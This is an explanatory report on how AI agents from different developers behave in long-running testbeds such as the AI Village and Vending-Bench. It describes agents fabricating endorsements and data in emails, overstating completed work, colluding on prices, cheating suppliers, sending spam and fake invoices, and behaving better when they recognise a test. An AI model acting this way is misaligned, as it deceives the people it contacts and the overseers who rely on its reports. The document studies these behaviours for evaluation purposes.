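# How AI models from different developers behave as long-running autonomous agents

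## What a long-running agent is and what could make two of them differ

A long-running agent is an AI model that works towards a goal for hours, days or months with little human steering. It is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use the same kind of model for chat. An LLM becomes an agent by using tools repeatedly. Anthropic, which develops Claude, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

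Since 2025, several projects have given the same open-ended goals to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Chinese developers. These projects include the AI Village, where a group of agents shares a chat room, and Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. The agents behaved differently from one another. Some invented partners, some gave up while there was still useful work to do, and some produced despairing or paranoid text. Each observation is of a model version, meaning one released model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. It may not hold for the whole model family, meaning the successive models of one developer that share a name and a training tradition, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, because several apparent family traits vanished or reversed within months.

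### One turn of the loop

A language model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. As Anthropic explains in *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Claude cannot see earlier turns, so the software around it has to resend the past actions, tool descriptions and instructions every time. This software, called a scaffold or harness, supplies the model's prompt, tools and memory, and manages turn-taking.

Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the cycle that agents in that project repeat. The scaffold first assembles a prompt that begins with the operators' description of the situation, the available tools and the current goal. Next comes the agent's memory, which is text it wrote earlier, and then recent chat messages from other agents and the agent's own latest actions and the thoughts that accompanied them. The model reasons about what to do in text called its chain of thought, which developers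 often show to outsiders only as a summary made by another model. The model then uses one tool, for instance to click at certain coordinates, type a line or message the group. The server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and sends it in a new prompt, and the cycle repeats.

The agent has access only to the parts of its past that the scaffold supplies, but the complete history can be stored elsewhere. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps an append-only log of everything that happened outside the model's context, and the scaffold can fetch parts of that log on request. An observer with access to such a log can see more of the agent's past than the agent can, and can therefore check the agent's claims.

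Agents described as running in the same scaffold usually have only approximately the same one. The Village operators give Gemini agents a couple of extra instructions to prevent mistakes those agents kept making, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which cannot process images, uses only typed commands. The operators also ran a second Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold for four months. Binksmith reports that they noticed no major difference in competence, but this is an impression rather than a measurement, and it doesn't cover honesty or mood.

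### Why agents rewrite their own memory

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. Larger windows help less than one might expect. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every token (a word or piece of a word) can attend to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, and recall becomes less accurate as the window fills. Anthropic reports this decline, called "context rot", in all models, though it is gentler in some.

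Scaffolds therefore clear the context window from time to time, after the agent has written notes for itself in a step called memory consolidation. About every 40 actions in the Village, the agent adds an entry to the end of its memory and starts a new session with that memory in the prompt. If the memory has grown too long, the agent must rewrite all of it to be shorter. *Improve your memory!* (2026), AI Digest's account of a day the operators devoted to memory, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found by trial that such a rewrite fails if it is shorter than 7,500 characters. Coding agents often use compaction instead, in which the model summarises a conversation nearing the limit and continues from the summary.

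Agents can forget simple facts. A Village agent may forget that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again. An agent can also fail to act on a note that is still in its memory. Claude Opus 4.7 sent a colleague the same feedback twice, although its memory contained a rule to check for repeats, and it concluded that rules in memory aren't applied automatically.

Summaries can also lose doubt, which is harder to notice. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary is a new text in another voice, and the change of voice can alter what reads as settled and how cautious the agent should be. An agent that doesn't know what the summary left out has little reason to look for it. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer and saw agents catch such problems within a session by going back to their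 action logs. But after enough summaries, only the conclusion was left. Claude Opus 4.5 described this as inheriting itself "in summary form."

In an invented example, an agent organising a quiz night emails a café to ask for its back room on 14 June. It receives an automatic reply that reads "Thank you, we will be in touch." At the first consolidation the agent writes, "Café replied, looks promising for 14 June, waiting for a definite yes." Forty actions later, while working on posters, it writes, "Venue: café, 14 June (they replied)." At the third consolidation it has to shorten its memory and writes, "Venue confirmed: café, 14 June." It then sends the invitations. A second agent copies the venue onto the event's website, and the first agent later takes that entry as further confirmation. The café still hasn't agreed to the booking, although each note went only slightly beyond the one before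 it.

Experiments have reproduced both halves of this story. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 compress eight notes into 25 words, with one claim marked as doubtful. When the doubt stood in brackets after the claim, it survived 21% of the time. In 28% of cases the model stored the claim as bare fact, and otherwise it dropped the claim altogether. Putting the doubt on a labelled line of its own raised survival to 44% and cut the bare facts to 11%. (Claude models also did the grading, though hand labels agreed on the direction.)

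Kwon's earlier paper, *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), tested how agents act on a fact stated without a source or hedge. Five models had to grant or refuse access requests from a user, Alice, whom a memory entry wrongly described as an administrator. Given the flat statement, all five granted unauthorised requests at the same high rate, and attributing the claim to an unnamed user made little difference except with Claude Haiku 4.5. When the entry included "probably", Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 granted none, while GPT-4o-mini, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B still granted between 24% and 40%. Two commercial memory products turned a hedged remark about Alice into an unhedged statement every time. All three models that Kwon tested with access to a reliable staff directory stopped granting unauthorised requests. These scenarios are small and constructed, but they fit the café case well,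 since in both the agent has to check a second source to avoid the error.

### How errors grow with length

Long tasks are hard partly because small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it finishes t steps with probability p^t. From this, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the length H at which the success rate falls to s, as H ≈ ln(s)/ln(p). At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693. Two models that look almost identical on a short test can therefore differ tenfold in how many steps they can complete.

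Real agents can correct themselves, and their accuracy can change during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words with number values and had them keep a running total, a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted wrong answers in the earlier conversation. Models that write a chain of thought before answering, as most current agents do, largely avoided this further drop. Such reasoning may not help with the café, though, because by the third consolidation the false note no longer looks like a mistake.

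Repeated consolidation does damage even when the notes start from correct material. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. They let it write lessons from the correct solutions and update those lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round it solved 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from the whole set in one pass, it stayed at 100%, which points to the rewriting and not the experience as the cause. The researchers then gave four newer models full control over their own memory on a longer stream of puzzles:

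| Model version | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined, and only Claude Sonnet 5 ended up performing better than it would have without memory. A test that stopped at the peak would not have shown any of these declines.

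An agent's memory can also perpetuate errors. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) uses the term "error reproduction" for a cycle in which a faulty note shapes the agent's actions, and the record of those actions leads to new notes with the same fault. When there are several agents, the cycle also runs through the other agents' memories. In a Village game about hidden saboteurs, the group voted out an agent that had suffered a technical failure. The next day, an operator explained that the failure was real. According to Kozobarich, the others let their vote stand, and one of them recorded the agent in its memory as "falsely claiming platform issues".

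### Where different habits could come from

Developers first pre-train a model to predict large amounts of text, then shape how it acts in post-training, using example answers, graded attempts and written principles. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. If that is right, two developers could start from much the same text and end up with different characters. Developers also aim for different behaviour. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, but its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can teach unintended behaviour, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then act differently in a new situation. Running a shop unsupervised for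 months could well be such a situation. The intended behaviour may also differ between successive GPT versions, since *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the document around five values.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence that models from different developers differ. It tested twelve models on more than 300,000 dilemmas, each forcing a choice between two reasonable values. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini 2.5 Pro emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok 4 efficiency. But the study included only one model each from Google and xAI, which is too few to show what either developer's models have in common. Even two models from the same developer, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, disagreed strongly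 on more than 9,000 of the dilemmas.

Versions also differ in how they handle memory and context limits. Anthropic compared two Claude models playing Pokémon after 14,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had filled 31 files with what characters in the game had told it, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. Claude Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and kept ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its own failures. In another of the company's agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end its work early as it neared its context limit. The engineers changed the scaffold to compensate, then found that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer stopped early.

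### Why short tests miss these habits

Each dilemma in that 2025 comparison called for a single answer, as do most chatbot tests. Benchmarks for agents go further, using large sets of automatically graded tasks, but many record only whether the agent reached the goal. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for adding a few long, messy, real tasks and reading the logs closely. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, and a pass-or-fail grader would have recorded only that. The logs showed that it had made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers and had once forgotten where it had stored its login details, which was the only avoidable reason a human had to step in.

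Some habits also take time to appear. The AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes agents promoting a puzzle game to journalists and podcasters by email. Most of the Claude agents began accurately and drifted from the facts after about five to ten messages, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 made things up from the start. The operators also found that OpenAI's o3 often invented placeholder data, such as a made-up account name, and later treated it as real, which they saw no other agent do. Someone who read only one email or one session would probably have missed both patterns.

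A run is one complete trial of an agent in a testbed from a fresh start. Long runs are expensive, so researchers often have only a handful per model, or one. Kapoor and colleagues warn that variation between runs can exceed the differences between agents, and that such tests cannot cleanly rank models. Small samples can also mislead in cheaper experiments. Kwon first tested ten claims and found that labelled doubts helped Claude Haiku and Opus models but not Sonnet models. With sixty claims, Sonnet 4.5 benefited about as much as Haiku 4.5.

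The behaviours worth comparing are those that emerge over hours or months of operation. Truthful reporting comes first, because operators often read only the agent's own account, which the log may not support. Persistence concerns whether an agent that keeps failing tries something new, repeats itself or stops. Some repeatedly failing agents write text full of despair, self-reproach or suspicion, which an observer can record as distress-like output without claiming anything about what the model feels. Agents that trade can be compared on how they treat customers who want a discount and rivals who propose a deal on prices. Agents in teams have to divide the work, decide whom to follow, and settle what to believe when a teammate's notes are wrong.

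## Choosing a testbed in which different models pursue the same goal

Comparing such habits fairly requires giving different models the same goal under similar conditions. Ideally, each model would also start afresh several times, so that one unlucky run isn't mistaken for a habit, and the environment would be realistic enough for the results to hold outside the test. No testbed offers all of this, and most of the evidence comes from two that have nearly opposite weaknesses. Agents in the AI Village work on the real internet, but their history has never been rerun. Vending-Bench can put agents through the same simulated year many times, but its suppliers and customers are software.

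### The AI Village

The non-profit Sage has run the AI Village every weekday since 1 April 2025. Each agent has its own Linux computer with internet access, a Google account for email and documents, and a GitHub account for code. The agents talk in a group chat. The operators set a goal by posting it in the chat and adding a reminder to every agent's prompt. Goals lasted between one and four weeks in 2025, and Binksmith writes that the agents now usually get a new one each Monday. Many goals, such as raising money for charity, require cooperation. Others are contests, such as a chess tournament, and in some weeks the agents choose their own goals. After posting the goal, the operators send perhaps one to four more messages a week to steer the agents.

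The group has grown, which complicates comparisons over time. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that four agents worked two hours a day from April to June, seven worked three hours from July to September, and ten worked four to five hours from October to December. By 2026 there were more than 15, working four hours a day at a total cost of about $10,000 a month. Models joined as developers released them, so they haven't all attempted the same goals. According to AI Digest's timeline, Claude Opus 4 competed in June and July 2025 to earn the most from a merchandise store, but GPT-5 didn't join until 18 August. xAI hardly features in the 2025 record. Grok 4 joined in August, and the operators retired it in October because it couldn't use the tools.

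The operators now usually split the chat into two rooms. #best holds the most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, plus the best open-source model, and #rest holds all the others. This lets the strongest models work undistracted and shows how older ones fare. It also confounds comparisons between the rooms, because the models differ in both their abilities and the models they work with. A new Claude may seem more truthful than an old one partly because no other model in its room is spreading false information.

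In the first months, anyone watching could write in the chat. Viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on errands and sometimes fooled them. During the merchandise contest, the agents fell for a hoax about surging squirrel stocks. The operators then closed the chat to humans, but their accounts differ on when. Binksmith says it stayed open until August, while Tekofsky says it closed midway through the merchandise contest, which was over by mid-July. Anyone citing behaviour from that summer should check the transcript for human messages.

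A later rule limits contact with strangers. Before writing to real people or posting on sites meant for humans, an agent must submit the recipient and the text to the operators, who approve the request only if the message would provide substantial value to the recipient. Agents need no approval to answer people who wrote first, or to contact AIs outside the Village. Sage introduced the rule because agents often overrated how welcome their messages would be. Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships or users. The rule is sensible, but it makes later evidence harder to interpret, because a newer model that sends no spam may be better behaved, or the operators may have rejected its requests.

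A more basic limit is that nearly every model has a single instance in the Village, with a single memory. Tekofsky cites Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recorded repeated interface errors during the merchandise contest and came to expect its next misclick to be a system fault too. A fresh copy might never have formed that expectation. Tekofsky therefore calls events in the Village "existence proofs", because they show that a model can behave in a certain way but not how often it would.

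Working in a group can also change how agents behave. In a contest to complete as many games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating, and other agents switched to them. When the operators repeated the contest without shared information, each agent stuck with the first game it found. In a few other trials, one agent working alone on a Village goal typically achieved about as much as the whole group.

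The Village's great strength is the more than a year of transcripts that Sage has released to researchers, who can count how often each agent overstates its success instead of relying on the best-known anecdotes. Summaries are a poor substitute for these transcripts. For example, an entry that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for AI Digest's timeline credits Claude Opus 4 with completing more than 50 benchmark tests in the summer of 2025. Tekofsky writes that Opus 4 claimed more than 50 but had done only a fraction of them, so Sonnet 4.5 had apparently repeated Opus 4's exaggeration as fact.

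### Vending-Bench, from one machine to a market

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, began with a simulation. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said in a talk (AI Engineer, 2026) that in 2024 he wanted to know whether a model could keep a business going, and that a vending machine seemed more manageable than a whole company.

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the first version. An agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It looks for suppliers, orders stock by email, fills the machine and sets prices. Each task is easy, but doing them all consistently over more than 20 million tokens is hard. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. A formula simulates customers' purchases using each product's reference price, base level of sales and price elasticity, which sets how quickly sales fall as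 the price rises. With an elasticity of −2, for instance, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by about 20%, before adjustments for factors such as season and weather.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that went wrong because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or became absorbed in an irrelevant crisis. Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the context window filling up, so lost memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

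Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 and the daily fee but fixes the length at one simulated year and makes conditions harder. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods after a deal. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a web summary of the benchmark, the agent also pays for the text it produces, and the scaffold trims its context at about 69,000 tokens.

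The score is the money in the bank at the end of the year, and according to the prompt, the agent will be "judged solely on" this balance. This makes the goal clear, but it probably also affects how the agent behaves. A model that refuses refunds under this prompt, which mentions no other consideration, might treat customers better under an ordinary business's prompt.

A high balance is also little evidence of how the agent earned it. Andon Labs found that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices. An agent can get a good price by bargaining honestly or by inventing a competitor's quote, and only the logs show which it did. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number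 up on purpose. Researchers can apply such a strict rule because the simulator controls everything the agent receives.

Vending-Bench Arena is a further version in which several agents run machines at the same location. They can trade, cooperate or undercut one another, and Andon Labs scores each separately. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the rivals email each other under pseudonyms. Agents in Arena can fix prices, which a lone agent cannot do, and *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that misconduct is more marked there than in solo runs.

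Adding rivals takes away some control, because each agent's surroundings then depend on what the others do. In September 2026, Andon Labs ran four Arena games in which GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Claude Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three had earned more when run alone, and in those solo runs Grok 4.7 had finished ahead of Opus 5.5. A different set of rivals might have changed the order again. It can also be unclear which version a figure comes from. Vending Times gives $11,182 as Claude Opus 5's average balance in a contest against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, but Andon Labs lists the same figure as the model's solo average.

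### The solo leaderboard in late 2026

The table combines the most recent solo figures from three sources. Andon Labs' September 2026 leaderboard ranks GPT-6 Astra first, and the company's 24 September post adds three newer models. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item of 15 November, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon above GPT-6 Astra and places Claude Fable 5.2 twelfth. The table omits some models, including at least five that rank above Fable 5.2.

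| Model version | Average balance after one simulated year | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 | September 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | November 2026 |
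| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | September 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 | September 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 ± $1,084 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 ± $1,346 | September 2026 |

The leaderboard averages five runs per model, and the September post averages six. With so few runs, only large differences between models mean much. Claude Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, far less than the margin of error on either score, while GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5 by more than $4,000, which exceeds both margins combined. There are few runs partly because they are expensive. One simulated year costs $104 in fees for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra, so five runs of Astra cost about $4,000.

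The scores support few conclusions about model families, because models in the same family can score very differently. Claude Opus 5 earned twice as much as Claude Fable 5.1, which averaged $5,422. Grok 4.3 ended its year with $35, and Grok 4.7 with 300 times that. All the models still have much room to improve. The research group Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times the best score so far.

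### Agents that recognise the test

Claude Fable 5.2 may have ranked low partly because it believed it was taking a test. According to 新智元, citing a post by Andon Labs, the model remembered the Vending-Bench paper, including that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. When a supplier closed, it suspected a set-up, and when a customer complained, it suspected a test question. It was partly right, because Andon Labs had built both kinds of trouble into the simulation. The model placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the result, since the model also bargained weakly and had trouble remembering things.

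Recognising a test can change a model's honesty as well as its profits. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, simulations will make some of the newest models look better behaved than they are.

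*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models knew Vending-Bench was a simulation, so they may have cheated suppliers only because they knew nobody would get hurt. But one of Andon's founders rejects the comparison with a person playing a video game, because it is less clear that models distinguish simulation from reality reliably enough to refrain from cheating when the harm would be real. A more realistic testbed doesn't solve this problem. In the Village, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned about the date "in this simulation", although the websites and people there are real.

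### Real money, real shops and simulated towns

Some newer testbeds use real money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300 and a computer, told them to make as much money as possible, and left them running for 72 hours. None of them earned anything. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has Claude, GPT and Gemini agents start their own businesses. In early December 2026, the company listed 15 of these businesses, which had made 12 sales in total and had all lost money. When every agent fails, profit can't distinguish the models, so observers have to compare their behavior. In the Bottleneck Labs test, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, while Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam.

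Agents also run real shops, where human customers haggle and complain. In simulated towns such as Emergence World, agents live together and operators watch what kind of society forms. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 agents had three hours in the game Minecraft to "build a thriving civilization". All 50 ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, so the result can't show whether another model would have governed differently.

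| Testbed | Number of runs | Realism | Control | Length | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public village (AI Village) | One continuous history, with one instance of nearly every model | High: real websites, email and people | Low: goals, colleagues and rules change | Since April 2025, now four hours each weekday | Sage, a non-profit |
| Solo simulation (Vending-Bench 2) | Five or six per model version | Limited: software plays suppliers and customers | High: same start and rules, no rivals | One simulated year | Andon Labs, a company |
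| Market simulation (Vending-Bench Arena) | Four games in the September 2026 contest | Limited, but the rivals are real agents | Medium: each agent's market depends on the others | One simulated year | Andon Labs |
| Real shop (office vending machines) | Usually one per site | Very high | Low: customers and staff differ by site | Weeks to months | Andon Labs, with the host company |
| Simulated town (the Minecraft experiment) | One | Low | Medium: operators design the world, agents shape each other | Three hours | Y Combinator and Olam Labs |

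The choice of testbed depends on the question. Measuring how often a model version lies to suppliers requires repeated runs, which at present are practical only in a simulation. One case from the Village is enough to show that a model will send false claims to real charities. A claim about a difference between models is most convincing when the same versions differ in the same way in both kinds of testbed, because the two kinds have mostly different weaknesses.

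### The operators' interests

Andon Labs sells evaluations and works with the laboratories whose models it tests. Latent Space's *Reality*, the notes to a podcast with the company's founders, says that Andon was the only outside evaluator with its own section in Anthropic's report on testing Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also let Andon put a real vending machine in its office, and according to the prompt Anthropic published for that shop, Andon charges by the hour for physical work. By the time of Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had installed seven machines, all at AI companies or firms close to the industry.

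Since September 2026, the company has also stood to gain if people come to trust AI agents to run businesses. It has opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform on which outsiders can hand a business over to an agent, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026). It also built Vending-Bench partly to test for dangerous capabilities, and it warns that large numbers of unattended AI businesses could cause more accidents.

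Andon Labs has still published results that embarrass a partner. It reported that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. Selection is the harder problem, because readers of the company's posts mostly see averages and the excerpts the company picked.

Sage has no comparable business with the laboratories that would influence its account of the Village, but it is a charity that asks for donations and shares highlights and "fun moments" with the public, which favours memorable episodes over typical ones. Binksmith acknowledges that the team can draw attention to only a fraction of the agents' activity. Researchers can correct for this by counting behaviour across the released transcripts, including those from weeks without memorable episodes.

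## Checking an agent's reported progress against its record

To find out whether an agent's chat messages, status notes and final write-ups are true, an observer has to compare them with what the agent did. It helps to first split each report into claims small enough to check. For example, "We contacted 40 charities and three have adopted the tool" contains at least four claims: the agent wrote the emails, 40 of them arrived, some charities replied, and three now use the tool.

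The observer then looks for evidence that would settle each claim. For emails, they check the sent folder, the delivery-failure notices and the replies. For software, they read the code and the test output, or simply run the program. Some claims match nothing in the record. For example, an agent might write that teachers use its game every morning when it has never heard from a teacher or seen any usage data. The lack of any source is evidence that the agent made the claim up.

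The harder step is working out how a mismatch came about. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in agents, defines deception as misrepresenting the situation in pursuit of a goal, so that what the agent states or does departs either from the information available to it or from the real state of its environment. Those two can differ. An agent that reads a false note in its memory and repeats it is wrong about the world but faithful to its information. The observer therefore has to reconstruct what the agent had in its context when it made the claim, and can then sort the mismatches like this:

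| Kind of mismatch | What the log shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Something the agent had read supported the false claim | An agent repeats a colleague's mistaken figure |
| Fabrication without stated intent | Nothing the agent had read supported the claim, or something contradicted it | An agent quotes testimonials that nobody wrote |
| Fabrication with stated intent | As above, and the agent's reasoning announced the invention beforehand | An agent decides to make up a web address, then reports it as real |

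This sorting works for false statements, but a report can mislead without containing one. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) labels misleading events as falsification, concealment or equivocation, and doesn't count an honest failure or a limitation that the agent disclosed. The benchmark has 477 tasks that put the agent under some kind of pressure, each paired with a version without the pressure. If an agent misreports only in the pressured version, general carelessness can't be the whole cause.

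These checks depend on an intact log, which has been a safe assumption so far. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI agent evaluation group METR, includes 25 incidents that combined overreach with deception, and five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But someone still has to check the logs, and a search can miss things. NIST, the US standards institute, used a tool to search old agent transcripts for cheating and had people confirm each successful case it found. NIST warns that its figures count only what the tool detected and aren't an absolute measure of how any model behaves.

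### How a rejection became a worldwide deployment

In late 2025 the AI Village's operators told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool for checking whether someone is eligible for benefits. It and three other agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 3.7, then emailed charities to promote the tool. Heifer International was the only charity that replied. According to AI Village's account, two of the charity's representatives wrote separately to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and both explicitly said no.

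Opus 4.1 read Heifer's reply correctly. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and that this showed the charity had reviewed the tool. The reply said only that Heifer couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this gave them "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product. All four Claude agents built on this claim over the following tens of emails.

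| Claim in the emails | Agent | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Heifer finds the tool valuable | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer had turned it down |
| Heifer tested how fast the tool loads | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | o3, another agent, had done that |
| Heifer praised its potential for addiction recovery programmes | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | No such remark |
| Heifer has fully adopted the tool, and one or two more charities are joining | Claude Haiku 4.5 | No charity had adopted it |
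| Heifer has validated the tool and is deploying it globally | Claude Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.1 had received a rejection of its own |

Sonnet 4.5 seems to have made an error at first by reading a polite letter too hopefully. The others arguably made an error too when they repeated a colleague's claim that Heifer had validated the tool. But nobody had told Haiku 4.5 about a full adoption or Sonnet 3.7 about addiction recovery, so those claims were fabrications. The operators found no stated intent behind them.

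Opus 4.1 is the strangest case because forgetting can't explain what it wrote. Its memory, which the scaffold put into every prompt, contained both Sonnet 4.5's "social proof" and a note of its own rejection. The operators suggest "doublethink", meaning that the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing, which describes the behaviour well enough but doesn't explain it.

A second batch of emails gives a better clue to why the agents made false claims. They had built a daily puzzle game and were promoting it to games journalists and podcasters, and this time no misread letter had prompted the claims. Haiku 4.5 still wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game, and Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers used it as a warm-up. Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and user numbers. Its chain of thought about the numbers said only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate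 relevance", which reads like a plan for what a persuasive email should contain, with no check that the metrics existed. If so, the agents made these claims because promotional emails usually include claims like them.

It would also fit the fact that Sonnet 3.7 had seemed the most truthful agent in the Village until then. The operators had based that view mostly on its other work, and its emails turned out to be quite different. A difference between one agent's chat messages and another's sales emails may reflect the kind of writing rather than the agents.

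### Seven emails against three hundred

Over two weeks, the four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails across the two goals. Only a few dozen reached a person, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. An agent that measured its outreach by counting sent messages would therefore overstate it, even though the count would match its sent folder.

o3 sent no emails. GPT-5 sent seven, which were much like the Claude ones, including the claims about Heifer and some invented endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote seven, and the operators judged it the most honest agent in the Village so far, largely because all seven were truthful.

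Seven emails are too few to distinguish an honest agent from one that lies fairly often. An agent that invents something in one email out of five has about a 21% chance of sending seven in a row with no inventions (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). If half its emails contained inventions, which is a lower rate than the Claude agents had, the chance would be under 1%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro probably did behave differently from the Claude average.

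The comparison is even weaker than this suggests, because most of the Claude agents began inventing things about the puzzle game only after five to ten emails. Judged on their first seven emails, some of them would have looked about as good as Gemini. A fair comparison would use each agent's first seven emails, or agents that had all sent 70, but nobody has published either. The operators thought GPT-5 might have made wilder claims if it had kept writing.

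The rate of false claims is better evidence about the model, but the total matters more to the charities, so both are worth counting. The Claude agents did by far the most damage by the second measure, partly because they were the ones that kept working on the outreach.

### Placeholders that turn into facts

o3's false claims had a different origin. With a fresh memory, it tried to create a Twitter account, got stuck, and proposed a made-up name and password to be going on with. There is nothing dishonest in this. Programmers use placeholders all the time. But the word "placeholder" is easy to drop when the agent compresses its memory. After that, the note contains an account name and a password, and the agent has no reason to doubt them.

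To test this explanation, the AI Village operators checked how often each agent invented such data and later forgot it was fake. Only o3 did this regularly. While the operators were writing up the result, o3 failed to find some data it needed and recorded "synthetic" data in its memory instead. Its fabrications were also unusually plausible. When asked to make a personal website, o3 made up an entire person called Alex Doe. The most damaging example was a contact list of 93 people who didn't exist.

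These cases are hard to classify. In the session where o3 reports the false fact, its memory supports what it writes, so an observer who reads only that session will record an error. Someone who traces the fact back to its first appearance will find that o3 made it up and openly labelled it as invented. The later claim looks dishonest, but o3 was not being dishonest at either point. Reviewers therefore have good reason to search the whole log for the first mention of any surprising name, number or address.

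Memory loss can't account for all of o3's false statements. When viewers called for a public vote on its leadership and asked for the results, o3 invented results in its own favour without checking. OpenAI's models don't seem to share this habit in general. Tekofsky writes that GPT-5.2, which joined the Village later in 2025, had not invented resources such as a phone or a budget, which o3 had done.

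### Overclaimed benchmarks and games

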